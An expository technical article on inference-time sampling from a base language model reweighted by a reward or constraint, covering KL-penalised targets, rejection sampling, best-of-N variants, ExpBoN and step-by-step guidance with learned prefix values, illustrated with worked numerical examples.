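# Sampling from a reward-reweighted language model at inference time

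## The base model, the weight and the target distribution

Given some text, a large language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that could come next. It produces a response by drawing one token according to these probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating. The model's training determines how likely it is to give each response to a prompt. Users often want a narrower range of responses, such as those that parse as a database query or that a proof checker will accept. They can train the model further, or they can leave it as it is and change how they draw responses from it after the prompt arrives, a stage known as inference time or test time.

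Much of the work on the second route defines a new distribution by multiplying the probability of every possible response by a number that measures how desirable the response is, then rescaling the results to add up to one. The task is to sample from this distribution. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, call this problem test-time alignment and count constrained generation, posterior inference and test-time reinforcement learning among its cases.

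### From next tokens to a reweighted distribution

Let y stand for a complete response with tokens y₁, y₂, …, y_T, the last of which marks the end. The model's probability for the whole response is the product of its next-token probabilities:

p(y) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · … · p(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Every factor also depends on the prompt, which the notation omits because it is fixed. The product is exact by the chain rule of probability. With this factorization, it takes little computation to draw a response from p or to compute p(y) for a given response, though commercial models behind an interface often allow only drawing responses. The model that supplies p is the *base model*. Its parameters, the numbers set by training, stay frozen unless stated otherwise. Engineers also call these parameters "weights", but they are unrelated to the weight defined next.

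A *weight function* w(y) gives each complete response a non-negative number. Some papers call it a tilt, others a potential. The *target distribution* is the base model reweighted by w:

target(y) = p(y) · w(y) / Z, where Z = the sum of p(y) · w(y) over all responses

Z is the *normalising constant*. It makes the target probabilities sum to one, and it equals the average weight of responses sampled from the base model. Multiplying every weight by the same constant changes Z but not the target, so the target depends only on the ratios between weights. Two responses with equal weights have the same relative odds under the target as under the base model.

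A model with four possible responses can show most of what can go right or wrong. Its first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. Its second token is x with probability 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B, and otherwise it is y. A response is valid if it ends in x. Valid responses have weight 1 and the others have weight 0. The base model writes Ax with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and Bx with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so Z = 0.18. The target distribution gives Ax and Bx probability 1/2 each, because they are equally likely under the base model and have the same weight.

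Methods for sampling from the target are mostly approximate, so one needs ways to say how far a distribution q lies from it. The *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) from q to another distribution t is

KL(q, t) = the average of log(q(y)/t(y)) over responses y drawn from q

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q and t are equal. It is not symmetric. In the example, KL(target, p) is log(1/0.18), about 1.71 nats, while KL(p, target) is infinite because the base model puts 82% of its probability on responses that have zero probability under the target. The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1. In the example it is 0.82, and the event with the largest difference is "the response is invalid".

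A small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance, because twice the square of the total variation distance is at most the KL divergence. For instance, if the KL divergence is 0.02 nats, the probabilities that the two distributions give any event differ by at most ten percentage points. A small total variation distance does not guarantee a small KL divergence. A sampler that follows the target perfectly except for one invalid response in a thousand has a total variation distance of 0.001 from it and an infinite KL divergence. Total variation is therefore usually more informative when there is a hard rule.

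A third quantity, *whole-response coverage*, has more to do with compute than with error. It is the largest ratio of target probability to base probability over complete responses. This equals the largest weight divided by Z, which in the example is 0.5/0.09, or about 5.6. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, informally interpret it as the number of responses one must draw from the base model before a good one appears by chance. Despite the name, a high value is undesirable because it means the base model rarely produces what the target favours.

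### Why rewards enter through an exponential

A 0/1 rule converts directly into a weight, but the conversion is less obvious for a graded score. Suppose a *reward* r(y) scores each complete response. The distribution q with the highest average reward produces only the top-scoring response, or some mixture of responses tied for the top. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it follows even when both the reward's match to human preferences and the search for good responses are perfect. They list translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation among the tasks where researchers have seen such degeneration in practice, as a loss of fluency and variety.

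The standard remedy charges q for moving away from the base model:

J(q) = (average reward under q) − β · KL(q, p)

The number β > 0 is the *regularisation strength*. The smaller β is, the further q can move from the base model towards high-reward outputs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for turning a raw language model into an assistant, trains the model to maximise an objective of this kind.

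The best q has a closed form, and the proof takes a few lines. Define t(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z again the sum that makes t add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log(t(y)/p(y)) + β · log Z

Now average both sides over responses drawn from q and subtract the penalty, which is β times the average of log(q(y)/p(y)). The terms in p cancel. What remains is

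J(q) = β · log Z − β · KL(q, t)

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive and is zero only when q = t. So t is the unique optimum, with value β · log Z. Any other q gives a value lower by β · KL(q, t). The distribution t is a target as defined above, with weight w(y) = exp(r(y)/β).

In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) stresses that the result requires only the non-negativity of KL divergence, without calculus or Lagrange multipliers. When the set of responses is infinite, Z must also be finite, which an upper bound on the reward ensures. Dymetman also traces the formula through several fields that found it separately. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) derived it for control problems, and Ziebart (2010) derived it for reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. Work on fine-tuning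 language models later largely rediscovered it.

The exact shortfall is the part of the identity that matters most for sampling. Training a model on J and sampling from t are the same problem, and the same divergence measures the error in both. Rohatgi and colleagues use the identity to treat optimisation under a KL penalty as approximate sampling. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, go in the other direction. They rewrite a reinforcement learning objective as a divergence from a target, then train a model on samples from that target so as to do the sampling in advance.

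In the four-response example, if valid responses have reward 1 and invalid ones have reward 0, the exponential weight is exp(1/β) for Ax and Bx and 1 for the other two.

| Response | Base model | Target, β = 1 | Target, β = 0.25 | Target, hard rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ax | 0.09 | 0.187 | 0.461 | 0.5 |
| Ay | 0.81 | 0.619 | 0.076 | 0 |
| Bx | 0.09 | 0.187 | 0.461 | 0.5 |
| By | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0 |
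| Share valid | 18% | 37% | 92% | 100% |

At β = 1 the target is still mostly invalid, because one unit of reward is too small to offset the penalty for moving far from the base model. Always answering validly, in the proportions of the hard rule, earns an average reward of 1 but incurs a penalty of 1.71 nats, so J is −0.71. The unchanged base model scores 0.18, and the optimum scores 0.27.

At β = 0.25 the ranking changes. The optimum scores 0.591 and the hard rule scores 0.571, only 0.020 lower. A model that always answers Ax is also always valid, but it scores only 0.398 because it excludes Bx without earning any more reward. As β shrinks further, the ratio between the weights of invalid and valid responses, exp(−1/β), goes to zero. The target then approaches the hard rule, which keeps the base model's proportions among the valid responses; at β = 0.1 the target is 99.98% valid. This limit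 differs from setting β to zero, which removes the penalty. "Always Ax" and the even split then earn the same reward and the objective cannot separate them, whereas any positive β favours the even split.

Coverage grows from 2.1 at β = 1 to 5.1 at β = 0.25, and reaches 5.6 for the hard rule. A target that follows the reward more closely is further from what the base model writes on its own.

### The Bayesian reading

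Korbak and colleagues give the formula a second interpretation, as Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference updates a prior distribution by multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the evidence under it, then renormalising. In this interpretation, the base model p(y) is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the likelihood, Z is the overall probability of the evidence, and the target is the posterior.

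exp(r(y)/β) can be a probability only if the reward is never positive, which the derivation in the paper's appendix assumes. This assumption is not very restrictive, because if the reward has a maximum, one can subtract it from every score and the constant cancels in Z. In the example, the rewards become 0 for valid responses and −1 for invalid ones. The weight is then the probability that a hypothetical judge approves a response. At β = 0.25, the judge approves every valid response and approves an invalid one with probability exp(−4), about 1.8%. If the judge approves a response from the base model, the probability that it is valid is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.82 × 0.018), or 92%, the figure in the table.

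The judge and its observation are both imaginary. The likelihood is stipulated, and β sets how strict the judge is. Korbak and colleagues concede that their perspective offers limited guidance on choosing such settings. They also note that it does not yet explain why, during training from human feedback, average reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. This is perhaps unsurprising, because a posterior describes where training would end if it succeeded and gives little information about the path.

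This reading separates deciding which distribution one wants (modelling) from getting samples from it (inference). A poorly chosen reward gives a bad target even if the sampling is accurate, and a good target is of little use if the sampling is inaccurate. The separation also widens the choice of methods. Training a model on J is variational inference, which looks for a distribution close to the posterior among those the network can represent. Sampling methods can target the same posterior without training the base model.

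Korbak and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that reward maximisation degenerates without a divergence term, while methods outside reinforcement learning that minimise a divergence get comparable results, so the success is due to the divergence. This can be disputed because, as they show, folding the penalty into the reward turns J back into an ordinary expected reward, though one that depends on the model in training. The label matters little for sampling at inference time, since both descriptions have the same optimum.

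*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) puts the Bayesian reading into practice for agents built on proprietary models. Users of these models can send prompts and read answers but cannot access the parameters, so ordinary reinforcement learning is impossible. The method takes the closed model as the prior over whole trajectories, meaning the sequence of states an agent passes through in, say, an online shop, and samples from the posterior while the model stays frozen. It does train a separate, smaller network to predict future reward, but the target distribution is the same as in KL-penalised training.

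### Three uses of the same form

In constrained decoding the weight is 0 or 1. The rule is typically a grammar, because the programs that read a model's output (database engines, input validators, logic solvers) can fail on a single misplaced bracket. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, define the target as the language model's own distribution, restricted to the strings that the grammar accepts and renormalised. Z is then the probability that the base model obeys the rule unaided. There is a good reason to want this target over any other distribution that obeys the rule. For every q that produces only valid responses, KL(q, p) equals KL(q, target) plus log(1/Z), so the target is the valid distribution that disturbs the base model least. The usual tool, masking, which forbids at each step any token that would break the rule, samples from a different distribution.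 Korbak and colleagues give an example outside formal grammars, a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise talk as before. (Their formula prints the 0 and the 1 the wrong way round, though the sentence after it makes the intention plain.)

Posterior inference uses a graded weight. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) sets it up with a potential that evaluates the full sequence. The potential may be a model of human preferences or a verifier's estimate that a solution is correct. It may also measure how bad a response is, for red-teaming, where testers deliberately look for harmful outputs so that developers can train against them. The same mathematics applies when sampling from either end of the scale. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) applies the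 same form to reasoning, with the base model as the prior over chains of reasoning steps and the reward favouring high-quality solutions. A learned reward model is an estimate, unlike a parser, which is right about its grammar by definition, so a sampler that reaches the target exactly will also reproduce the reward model's mistakes.

In test-time reinforcement learning, one learns the reward r(y) only by trying y, for example by running a program against its tests or submitting a proof to a checker. The weight exp(r(y)/β) still defines a target distribution, but most of its values are unknown at the start, and finding each one takes a trial. Foster and colleagues formalise this kind of learning with a learner that submits responses, receives for each a noisy reward whose average is the true one, and can use earlier results to choose later responses. They count reward queries separately from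 samples drawn from the language model, since a human label or a formal verification can take far more resources than generating text. Their learner faces a stream of prompts and must end up performing well on average over them, whereas test-time reinforcement learning in the narrower sense works on a single problem, often by updating the model's parameters on it. *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (2026) treats such updates, too, as a way to sample from the reweighted distribution, under an added assumption about its structure.

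### The sum that nobody can compute

p(y) · w(y) is easy to compute for any one response if the base model's probabilities are available and the weight is known. The ratio of two responses' target probabilities is just as easy to compute, because Z cancels. Z itself is hard to compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, the sum has about 10⁴⁷⁰ terms, and Zhao and colleagues note that each prompt has its own normalising constant.

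Generating token by token does not avoid the sum. In the four-response example, the base model opens with A nine times in ten, whereas the target opens with A half the time. The token A alone doesn't reveal this difference, because A breaks no rule and can still lead to a valid response. Calculating the target's one half requires knowing how often the base model writes x after A and after B. In general, that means adding up the weights of every possible continuation. This sum has two terms for each opening token in the example, but 50,000⁹⁹ terms after the first token of a 100-token response. Özgü and colleagues call the corresponding sum for grammars intractable.

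Z is the average weight of a response from the base model, so when exact summation fails, one can estimate Z by drawing some responses and averaging their weights. This works well for Z = 0.18, because a hundred draws contain about eighteen valid responses, enough for a rough estimate of Z and a fair sample from the target. If the base model obeys the rule only once in a million attempts, a hundred draws will almost certainly contain no valid response, so the estimate of Z will be zero and there will be no valid sample to return.

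## Drawing whole responses: rejection, resampling and best-of-N

The simplest samplers draw complete responses from the base model, compute a weight for each and use the weights to choose which one to return. They don't need the base model's parameters or token probabilities, so they also work with commercial models that return only text. However, they can only return responses that the base model has generated, so they need more draws as good responses become rarer. Their guarantees cover how closely they match the target distribution, not how good the reward that defines it is.

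### Rejection sampling

Let w_max be the largest weight any response can have. Rejection sampling draws a response y from the base model and accepts it with probability w(y)/w_max. It repeats this until it accepts a response, then returns that response.

On each attempt, the chance of drawing and accepting a particular y is p(y) · w(y)/w_max. Summing over all responses gives Z/w_max, the chance that the attempt succeeds. Dividing the chance for y by this sum gives the probability that an accepted response is y, which is p(y) · w(y)/Z, the target probability. The method therefore samples exactly from the target without computing Z.

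The expected number of draws is one over the chance of success, or w_max/Z, which is the whole-response coverage C. In the four-response example, the hard rule takes 5.6 draws on average. The chance of having accepted nothing after n draws is (1 − 1/C)ⁿ, which falls below 1% after 24 draws under the hard rule.

The sampler needs w_max, or at least an upper bound M on the weights. A bound is easy to find for a 0/1 rule or a reward on a fixed scale, but harder for a learned reward model whose scores have no stated ceiling. Setting M above w_max keeps the method exact but raises the expected number of draws to M/Z. If M is too low, the sampler draws from a different distribution, because it accepts every response whose weight exceeds M with probability 1, as if that weight were M.

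Long responses can require too many draws to be practical. Suppose a prompt asks for ten independent items, each with the same four options as the running example, and all ten must be valid. The coverage is then about 5.6 to the tenth power, or about 28 million draws. Length causes a similar problem with graded rewards. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a sequence of m independent symbols, each with a score between 0 and 1, where the reward is the average score. The average score of a long sequence is rarely far from the base model's average, so a single draw exceeds that average by at least ε with probability at most exp(−2mε²). For an improvement of 0.1, this is at most 14% with 100 symbols and at most one in 485 million with 1,000.

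Real text does not consist of independent symbols, as the paper acknowledges. The expected number of draws also need not grow exponentially with response length. If a base model obeys a rule half the time at every length, rejection sampling takes two draws on average. The number can grow exponentially when each additional step brings a new chance of failure.

### Importance resampling

Unlike rejection sampling, importance resampling fixes the number of draws in advance and does not need w_max. It draws N responses and returns one of them, choosing each with probability proportional to its weight. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* calls this method soft best-of-N when the weight is exp(r/β). The weight can be anything computable from a finished response. For example, *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) combines scores from several language models and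 reward models into one weight and uses it to resample responses drawn from a single model.

The price of a fixed budget is bias. The probability that the method returns y is

q_N(y) = p(y) · w(y) · (average of 1/Ẑ), where Ẑ = (w(y) + the weights of N − 1 other draws)/N

The target has 1/Z in place of the average of 1/Ẑ. Ẑ estimates Z from N draws, one of which has to be y. A response with a large weight therefore increases its own denominator and is returned too rarely. Random variation in the other draws has the opposite effect, because the reciprocal of a noisy estimate is on average larger than the reciprocal of the true value, but this raises the probability of every response by nearly the same factor. For large N, responses heavier than the average weight under the target are therefore under-represented, and lighter ones over-represented, by a relative error proportional to 1/N. With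 N = 1, the method returns a sample from the base model.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that KL(target, q_N) is at most log(1 + v/N), where v is the variance of the weight under the base model divided by Z². Since v is at most the coverage minus one, a number of draws several times the coverage is enough for a close match. The paper's argument that the 1/N rate is the best possible omits a variance term as large as the terms it keeps. With that term restored, the total variation distance falls as 1/N and the KL divergence as 1/N². An exact calculation in *ExpBoN* (Liu, Wan and Gündüz, 2026), for a small example with three possible responses, agrees with the faster rate. At N = 10 the KL divergence was 0.006 nats, whereas the bound gives 0.045.

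When every weight is either 0 or 1, resampling has no 1/N error. All valid draws have weight 1, so it picks one of them uniformly at random, which gives an exact sample from the target. It fails only if none of the N draws is valid, which is also when rejection sampling with a limit of N draws fails.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. It has no β, and N controls both how much compute is used and how far the output moves from the base model.

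Let F(y) be the probability that a base-model draw has a reward no higher than r(y), and F⁻(y) the probability that its reward is strictly lower. All N draws have rewards no higher than r(y) with probability F(y)ᴺ, and all have strictly lower rewards with probability F⁻(y)ᴺ. When no two responses have the same reward, best-of-N therefore returns y with probability F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ. When responses tie, this is the probability of the whole tied group, and random tie-breaking divides it in proportion to the responses' base-model probabilities. In the running example, the invalid responses form a group with total probability 0.82, so best-of-N returns a valid response with probability 1 − 0.82ᴺ, which is 55% at N = 4 and 96% at N = 16. Valid outputs are still evenly split between Ax and Bx.

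For years, papers on best-of-N stated its KL divergence from the base model as exactly log N − (N − 1)/N. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is only an upper bound. To see why, the responses can be lined up from lowest to highest reward along the interval from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its base probability. A draw from the base model is then a uniformly random point u, and best-of-N takes the highest of N such points. The highest point has density N · uᴺ⁻¹, under which log u averages −1/N, so its divergence from the uniform distribution, the average of log(N · uᴺ⁻¹), is log N − (N − 1)/N. But the user sees only which response the point landed in, and discarding its exact position cannot increase the divergence.

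Equality therefore requires that this last step lose nothing, which happens when N = 1, or when rewards vary continuously and no single response has positive probability. For N above 1, a language model with finitely many responses always falls short of the bound, but often only slightly. Beirami and colleagues show that the gap is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. If every response has probability at most one in a billion, the gap at N = 100 is at most 0.00002 nats. The formula is thus reasonable for long free-form text, where two draws almost never give the same response.

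The formula can be badly wrong for short answers. In the running example, the true divergence at N = 4 is 0.34 nats, but the formula gives 0.64. As N grows, the true value levels off at 1.71 nats while the formula increases without limit. Plotting reward against the formula therefore makes best-of-N appear to move further from the base model than it does. Beirami and colleagues propose an alternative estimate based on the base probability of the returned response. They conjecture, but have not proved, that its average never falls below the true divergence. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests support the conjecture.

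### How best-of-N differs from the exponential target

Best-of-N responds only to the order of the rewards, whereas the exponential target also depends on their size. With just two reward levels this makes no difference to the shape of the distribution. In the running example, best-of-4 is exactly the exponential target at β = 0.59, and best-of-16 is the target at β = 0.22. With three levels the two can diverge considerably. The three-response example that Liu and colleagues use comes from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, and it has one common poor response, one that is slightly better and one that is rare and much better:

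| Response | Reward | Base model | Best-of-4 | Exponential target, same average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.016 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Slightly better | 0.164 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Much better | 0.820 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| KL divergence from base model | | 0 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

Both samplers have an average reward of 0.239, but best-of-4 is twice as far from the base model. It puts half its probability on the middle response, whose reward is only trivially higher than the poor one's. The exponential target barely changes the middle response's probability and puts more on the best response.

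When rewards are continuous, best-of-N exactly solves a KL-penalised problem, though usually for a different reward from the one the user supplied. Its density is N · uᴺ⁻¹, where u is the response's percentile, and this equals N · exp((N − 1) · log u). That is an exponential target with reward log u and β = 1/(N − 1).

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-N approaches the optimum under a KL constraint for long sequences from a simplified source, if N grows as exp(mδ), where m is the sequence length and δ > 0 sets the permitted divergence per token. This partly explains why the method works well in practice, but increasing the number of draws exponentially with length is impractical. At ordinary N, as Wang and colleagues note, best-of-N need not approximate the exponential target.

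### A random number of draws

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) brings best-of-N closer to the exponential target by making N random. Its method, Best-of-Poisson, draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one so that there is always at least one response, and uses the result as N. The only parameter, μ, can take any positive value, so it allows finer adjustment than a whole number N.

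They assume that rewards under the base model are uniform between 0 and 1. For the best response to score at most x, the guaranteed draw must do so, which has probability x, and so must every additional draw, which for a Poisson number has probability exp(−μ(1 − x)). Differentiating the product gives the density

(1 + μx) · exp(μ(x − 1))

The exponential target has a density proportional to exp(x/β), so Best-of-Poisson's density differs from it in shape only through the slowly changing factor 1 + μx. When Khalaf and colleagues matched the two distributions on average reward, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base model exceeded the optimum by at most 0.007 nats for every μ. At an average reward of 0.8, the KL divergence is 0.6169 nats for the optimum, 0.6175 for Best-of-Poisson, which uses 4.7 draws on average, and 0.6363 for best-of-4.

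The guaranteed draw causes this small gap. If one instead redraws the Poisson number whenever it is zero, the factor 1 + μx disappears and the output follows the exponential target exactly, with β = 1/μ. The average number of draws rises only to 4.8, which equals the coverage and therefore the average number of draws that rejection sampling needs.

The uniform assumption matters more than these figures suggest, because making a reward uniform can change the target. Khalaf and colleagues say the assumption loses little generality, since one can replace any reward by its percentile among the base model's responses. But in the table above, the best response scores five times as high as the middle one, and a percentile preserves only the fact that it ranks higher. Best-of-Poisson is therefore a near-exact sampler for a reward that is already a percentile. For other rewards, it ignores the size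 of the differences between scores, as best-of-N does.

### Adding noise to the scores

Soft best-of-N can also be carried out by adding independent standard Gumbel noise to each score r(yᵢ)/β and returning the response with the highest total. Each noise term can be generated as −log Eᵢ, where Eᵢ is an exponential waiting time with mean 1. Maximising r(yᵢ)/β − log Eᵢ is then the same as minimising Eᵢ/wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(r(yᵢ)/β).

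Each Eᵢ/wᵢ is the waiting time of an alarm that rings at rate wᵢ. Alarm i rings at time t with density wᵢ · exp(−wᵢt), and each other alarm j is still silent at t with probability exp(−wⱼt). Multiplying these terms together and integrating over t gives the probability that alarm i rings first, which equals wᵢ divided by the sum of all the weights. Soft best-of-N, also known as softmax selection, selects response i with this same probability.

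Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, arrive at the same algorithm through work on privacy. They add Gumbel noise to limit how much the selected responses reveal about the data of any one person whose preferences trained the reward model. The scale of the noise plays the role of β, so more privacy means staying closer to the base model. Their analysis also indicates that a small β can require many draws. For rewards with a range of 5 and β = 1, the guarantee reaches its asymptotic rate only after about 10,000 draws. Rejection sampling needs at most exp(5), or about 148, draws on average in the same setting, provided that the maximum reward is known.

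Liu and colleagues obtain much of this advantage with a small change. Their method, ExpBoN, replaces the Gumbel noise added to r(yᵢ)/β with exponential noise of mean 1, and still returns the response with the highest total. Exponential noise exceeds t ≥ 0 with probability exp(−t), so the noisy score of y reaches r_max/β, the highest score possible without noise, with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β). This equals w(y)/w_max, the acceptance probability in rejection sampling.

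Several responses may reach the ceiling. The exponential distribution has no memory, so the amount by which a noisy score overshoots the ceiling does not depend on which response it belongs to. Choosing the largest overshoot is then equivalent to choosing at random among responses that a rejection sampler would have accepted, each of which is an exact sample from the target. ExpBoN is thus rejection sampling with a limit on the number of draws and a sensible fallback: if no score reaches the ceiling, it returns the highest noisy score anyway. Its output distribution splits exactly:

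(1 − ρᴺ) · target + ρᴺ · fallback distribution, where ρ = 1 − 1/coverage

The total variation distance from the target is at most ρᴺ, and for large N the KL divergence shrinks in proportion to ρ²ᴺ. Unlike ordinary rejection sampling, the method needs r_max only if the user wants to stop at the first acceptance. Liu and colleagues also prove that, for any set of candidates and the same β, the method's expected reward is at least that of soft best-of-N.

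The difference is visible in the running example at β = 0.25, where the target is 92.3% valid:

| Draws | Best-of-N | Soft best-of-N | ExpBoN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.8% | 52.5% | 53.5% |
| 16 | 95.8% | 86.7% | 89.4% |
| 64 | above 99.9% | 91.7% | 92.3% |

Best-of-N passes the target and keeps rising, because more draws always mean more selection. The other two methods level off at 92.3%, and ExpBoN gets there with fewer draws. With only four draws, all three fall far short of the target, because 45% of the time none of the four responses is valid.

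In the three-response example, Liu and colleagues calculate a divergence from the target of 0.00036 nats for ExpBoN at N = 10, about a seventeenth of the figure for soft best-of-N. They repeated the comparison on candidates from a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with scores from a reward model. Each pool held 64 candidates for the next step of a solution, and they computed both samplers' output distributions exactly, treating the pool as the base distribution. ExpBoN's error again fell exponentially and soft best-of-N's polynomially. A pool of 64 equally likely candidates cannot have a coverage above 64, however, so this experiment does not test the case where good responses are extremely rare. (The paper's compute savings of 14% to 45% are for a system that applies the method step by step with a draft model and stops early. They do not measure ExpBoN on whole responses.)

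Even the exponential rate is slow when coverage is high. At a coverage of one million, ρᴺ is still 0.9999 after 100 draws, so ExpBoN returns its fallback 9,999 times in 10,000.

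## Scoring partial responses to steer generation step by step

The samplers described so far evaluate a response only once it is complete, so they use as much computation on a response that goes wrong at its third token as on one that goes wrong at its last. If a sampler can score unfinished responses, it can shift probability before each token towards continuations that tend to lead to high reward. With perfect scores, this gives an exact sample from the target distribution in a single pass, no matter how rarely the base model writes a good response on its own.

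### The prefix value

A *prefix* s is the beginning of a response, from no tokens to all of them. Its *prefix value* V(s) is the average weight of the responses that the base model would write from s. The value of the empty prefix is Z, and the value of a complete response is its weight. Under a 0/1 rule, V(s) is the probability that the base model's response satisfies the rule, given that it starts with s. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) calls this the survival probability, and Zhao and colleagues call a function that plays the role of V a twist.

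Write sv for the prefix s followed by the token v. The target's next-token probability is

target(v | s) = p(v | s) · V(sv) / V(s)

To prove this, we add up the target probabilities of all responses that begin with s. Each one is the base probability of s, times the base probability of the rest given s, times the weight, divided by Z. By the definition of V, the sum is p(s) · V(s)/Z. Likewise, the sum for sv is p(sv) · V(sv)/Z. Dividing the second sum by the first cancels Z and gives the formula, since p(sv)/p(s) is p(v | s). Probability theorists call this construction a Doob h-transform, a general way of conditioning a random process on a future event.

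The value of a prefix is also the average of the values one token later:

V(s) = the sum of p(v | s) · V(sv) over all tokens v

A sampler can therefore multiply the base probability of each token v by V(sv) and renormalise, without computing V(s) or Z. In the running example, V(A) = 0.1 and V(B) = 0.9. The products are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for B, so the sampler picks each first token half the time, which matches the target distribution. After either token, y has value 0, so the sampler always picks x.

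Scores that sound similar to the true value can give a different distribution. One such score is the highest weight that any continuation can reach. It is 1 after both A and B, so using it leaves A's probability at 0.9. Masking relies on a crude score of this kind. With a graded reward, scoring by the average reward also gives the wrong distribution. At β = 0.25, the true values are V(A) = 6.4 and V(B) = 49.2, which give A its target probability of 0.54. Dividing the average rewards of 0.1 and 0.9 by β and exponentiating gives 1.5 and 36.6 instead, which lowers A's probability to 0.27.

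A search that always keeps the highest-valued prefix can miss the best responses even when the values are exact. Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example in which responses are strings of 0s and 1s, all equally likely under the base model, and the weight is the reward itself. At length 20, every response that starts with 1 has a reward of 1/512. A response that starts with 0 has a reward of 1 if its second half is all zeros, and 0 otherwise. The value is 1/512 after an opening 1 and 1/1,024 after an opening 0, so a greedy search opens with 1 and gets a reward of 1/512. Beam search, which keeps the few highest-valued prefixes at each step, drops every prefix that starts with 0 within a few tokens and gets the same reward. Sampling from the target opens with 0 a third of the time, and those responses always have a reward of 1.

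### The cost of a guided step

If each step is a single token, the sampler can evaluate every candidate. Zhao and colleagues design the value network to make this practical for a whole vocabulary. If each step is a sentence, there are too many candidates to list, so the sampler can use rejection sampling within the step, with the prefix value as the weight.

The number of draws then depends on *per-step coverage*, the largest ratio of target to base probability for a single next step, given the prefix. This equals the largest value of V(sv)/V(s), by the identity. In the running example, the ratio is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for opening with A, 0.5/0.1 = 5 for opening with B, 1/0.1 = 10 for writing x after A, and 1/0.9 = 1.1 for writing x after B. Per-step coverage is 10.

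This is higher than the whole-response coverage of 5.6, although Rohatgi and colleagues state that per-step coverage can never exceed whole-response coverage. A response's ratio is the product of its steps' ratios, which for Ax is 0.56 × 10 = 5.6. A single step's ratio can exceed that product when the target produces the prefix before it less often than the base model does, as with the prefix A.

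For long responses, per-step coverage is usually far smaller than whole-response coverage, which multiplies the ratios of many steps. For the prompt with ten independent items, per-step coverage is still 10. Rejection sampling within each step takes about 106 token draws on average to write all ten items correctly, while rejection sampling on whole responses takes 28 million complete responses.

The saving comes from the information in the values, and no algorithm that scores only complete responses can match it. Rohatgi and colleagues consider algorithms that can only draw from the base model and score complete responses. To come within total variation distance 1/4 of the target on every problem with coverage up to C, such an algorithm must score at least a number of responses proportional to C. In the proof, only a random set containing a fraction 10/C of all responses has nonzero reward.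 An algorithm that scores at most C/40 responses has at most a one-in-four chance of finding any of them. If it finds none, all its scores are zero, as they would be if no response had a reward, and it can't give the right output in both cases.

Exact values usually require the intractable sum over continuations, so in practice samplers work with estimates.

### Learning the values

The most direct way to estimate V(s) is to draw complete responses from the base model, compute their weights, and train a network to predict the final weight from each prefix. Under squared error, the best prediction for a prefix is the average weight of the responses that begin with it, which is V(s). FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier to predict whether the finished text will have a desired property. Mudgal and colleagues (2023) used squared error for controlled decoding and called the network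 a prefix scorer. Neither method needs anyone to label individual steps.

The training signal is noisy when good outcomes are rare. Estimating a value by simple averaging, with a standard error of 10% of that value, takes about 11 completions for V(B) = 0.9, 900 for V(A) = 0.1, and 100 million for a value of one in a million. A network can need fewer completions per prefix because it shares information between similar prefixes, but it adds errors if it is too simple or its training stops before it reaches the best fit.

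Squared error is also a poor measure of accuracy here because the sampler depends on the ratios between values. If two candidate tokens have values 0.001 and 0.002, predicting 0.0015 for both gives a tiny squared error but removes the twofold preference for the second token. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee useful samples given only a bound on the absolute error of the values.

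Another approach trains the network to satisfy the averaging equation from one token to the next, with the values of complete responses fixed to their true weights. Zhao and colleagues relate this to soft Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method. SIXO (2022) trains a classifier to tell whether a prefix was drawn from the target or the base model. The target's probability for a prefix s is V(s)/Z times the base model's, so an ideal classifier's odds that s came from the target are proportional to V(s).

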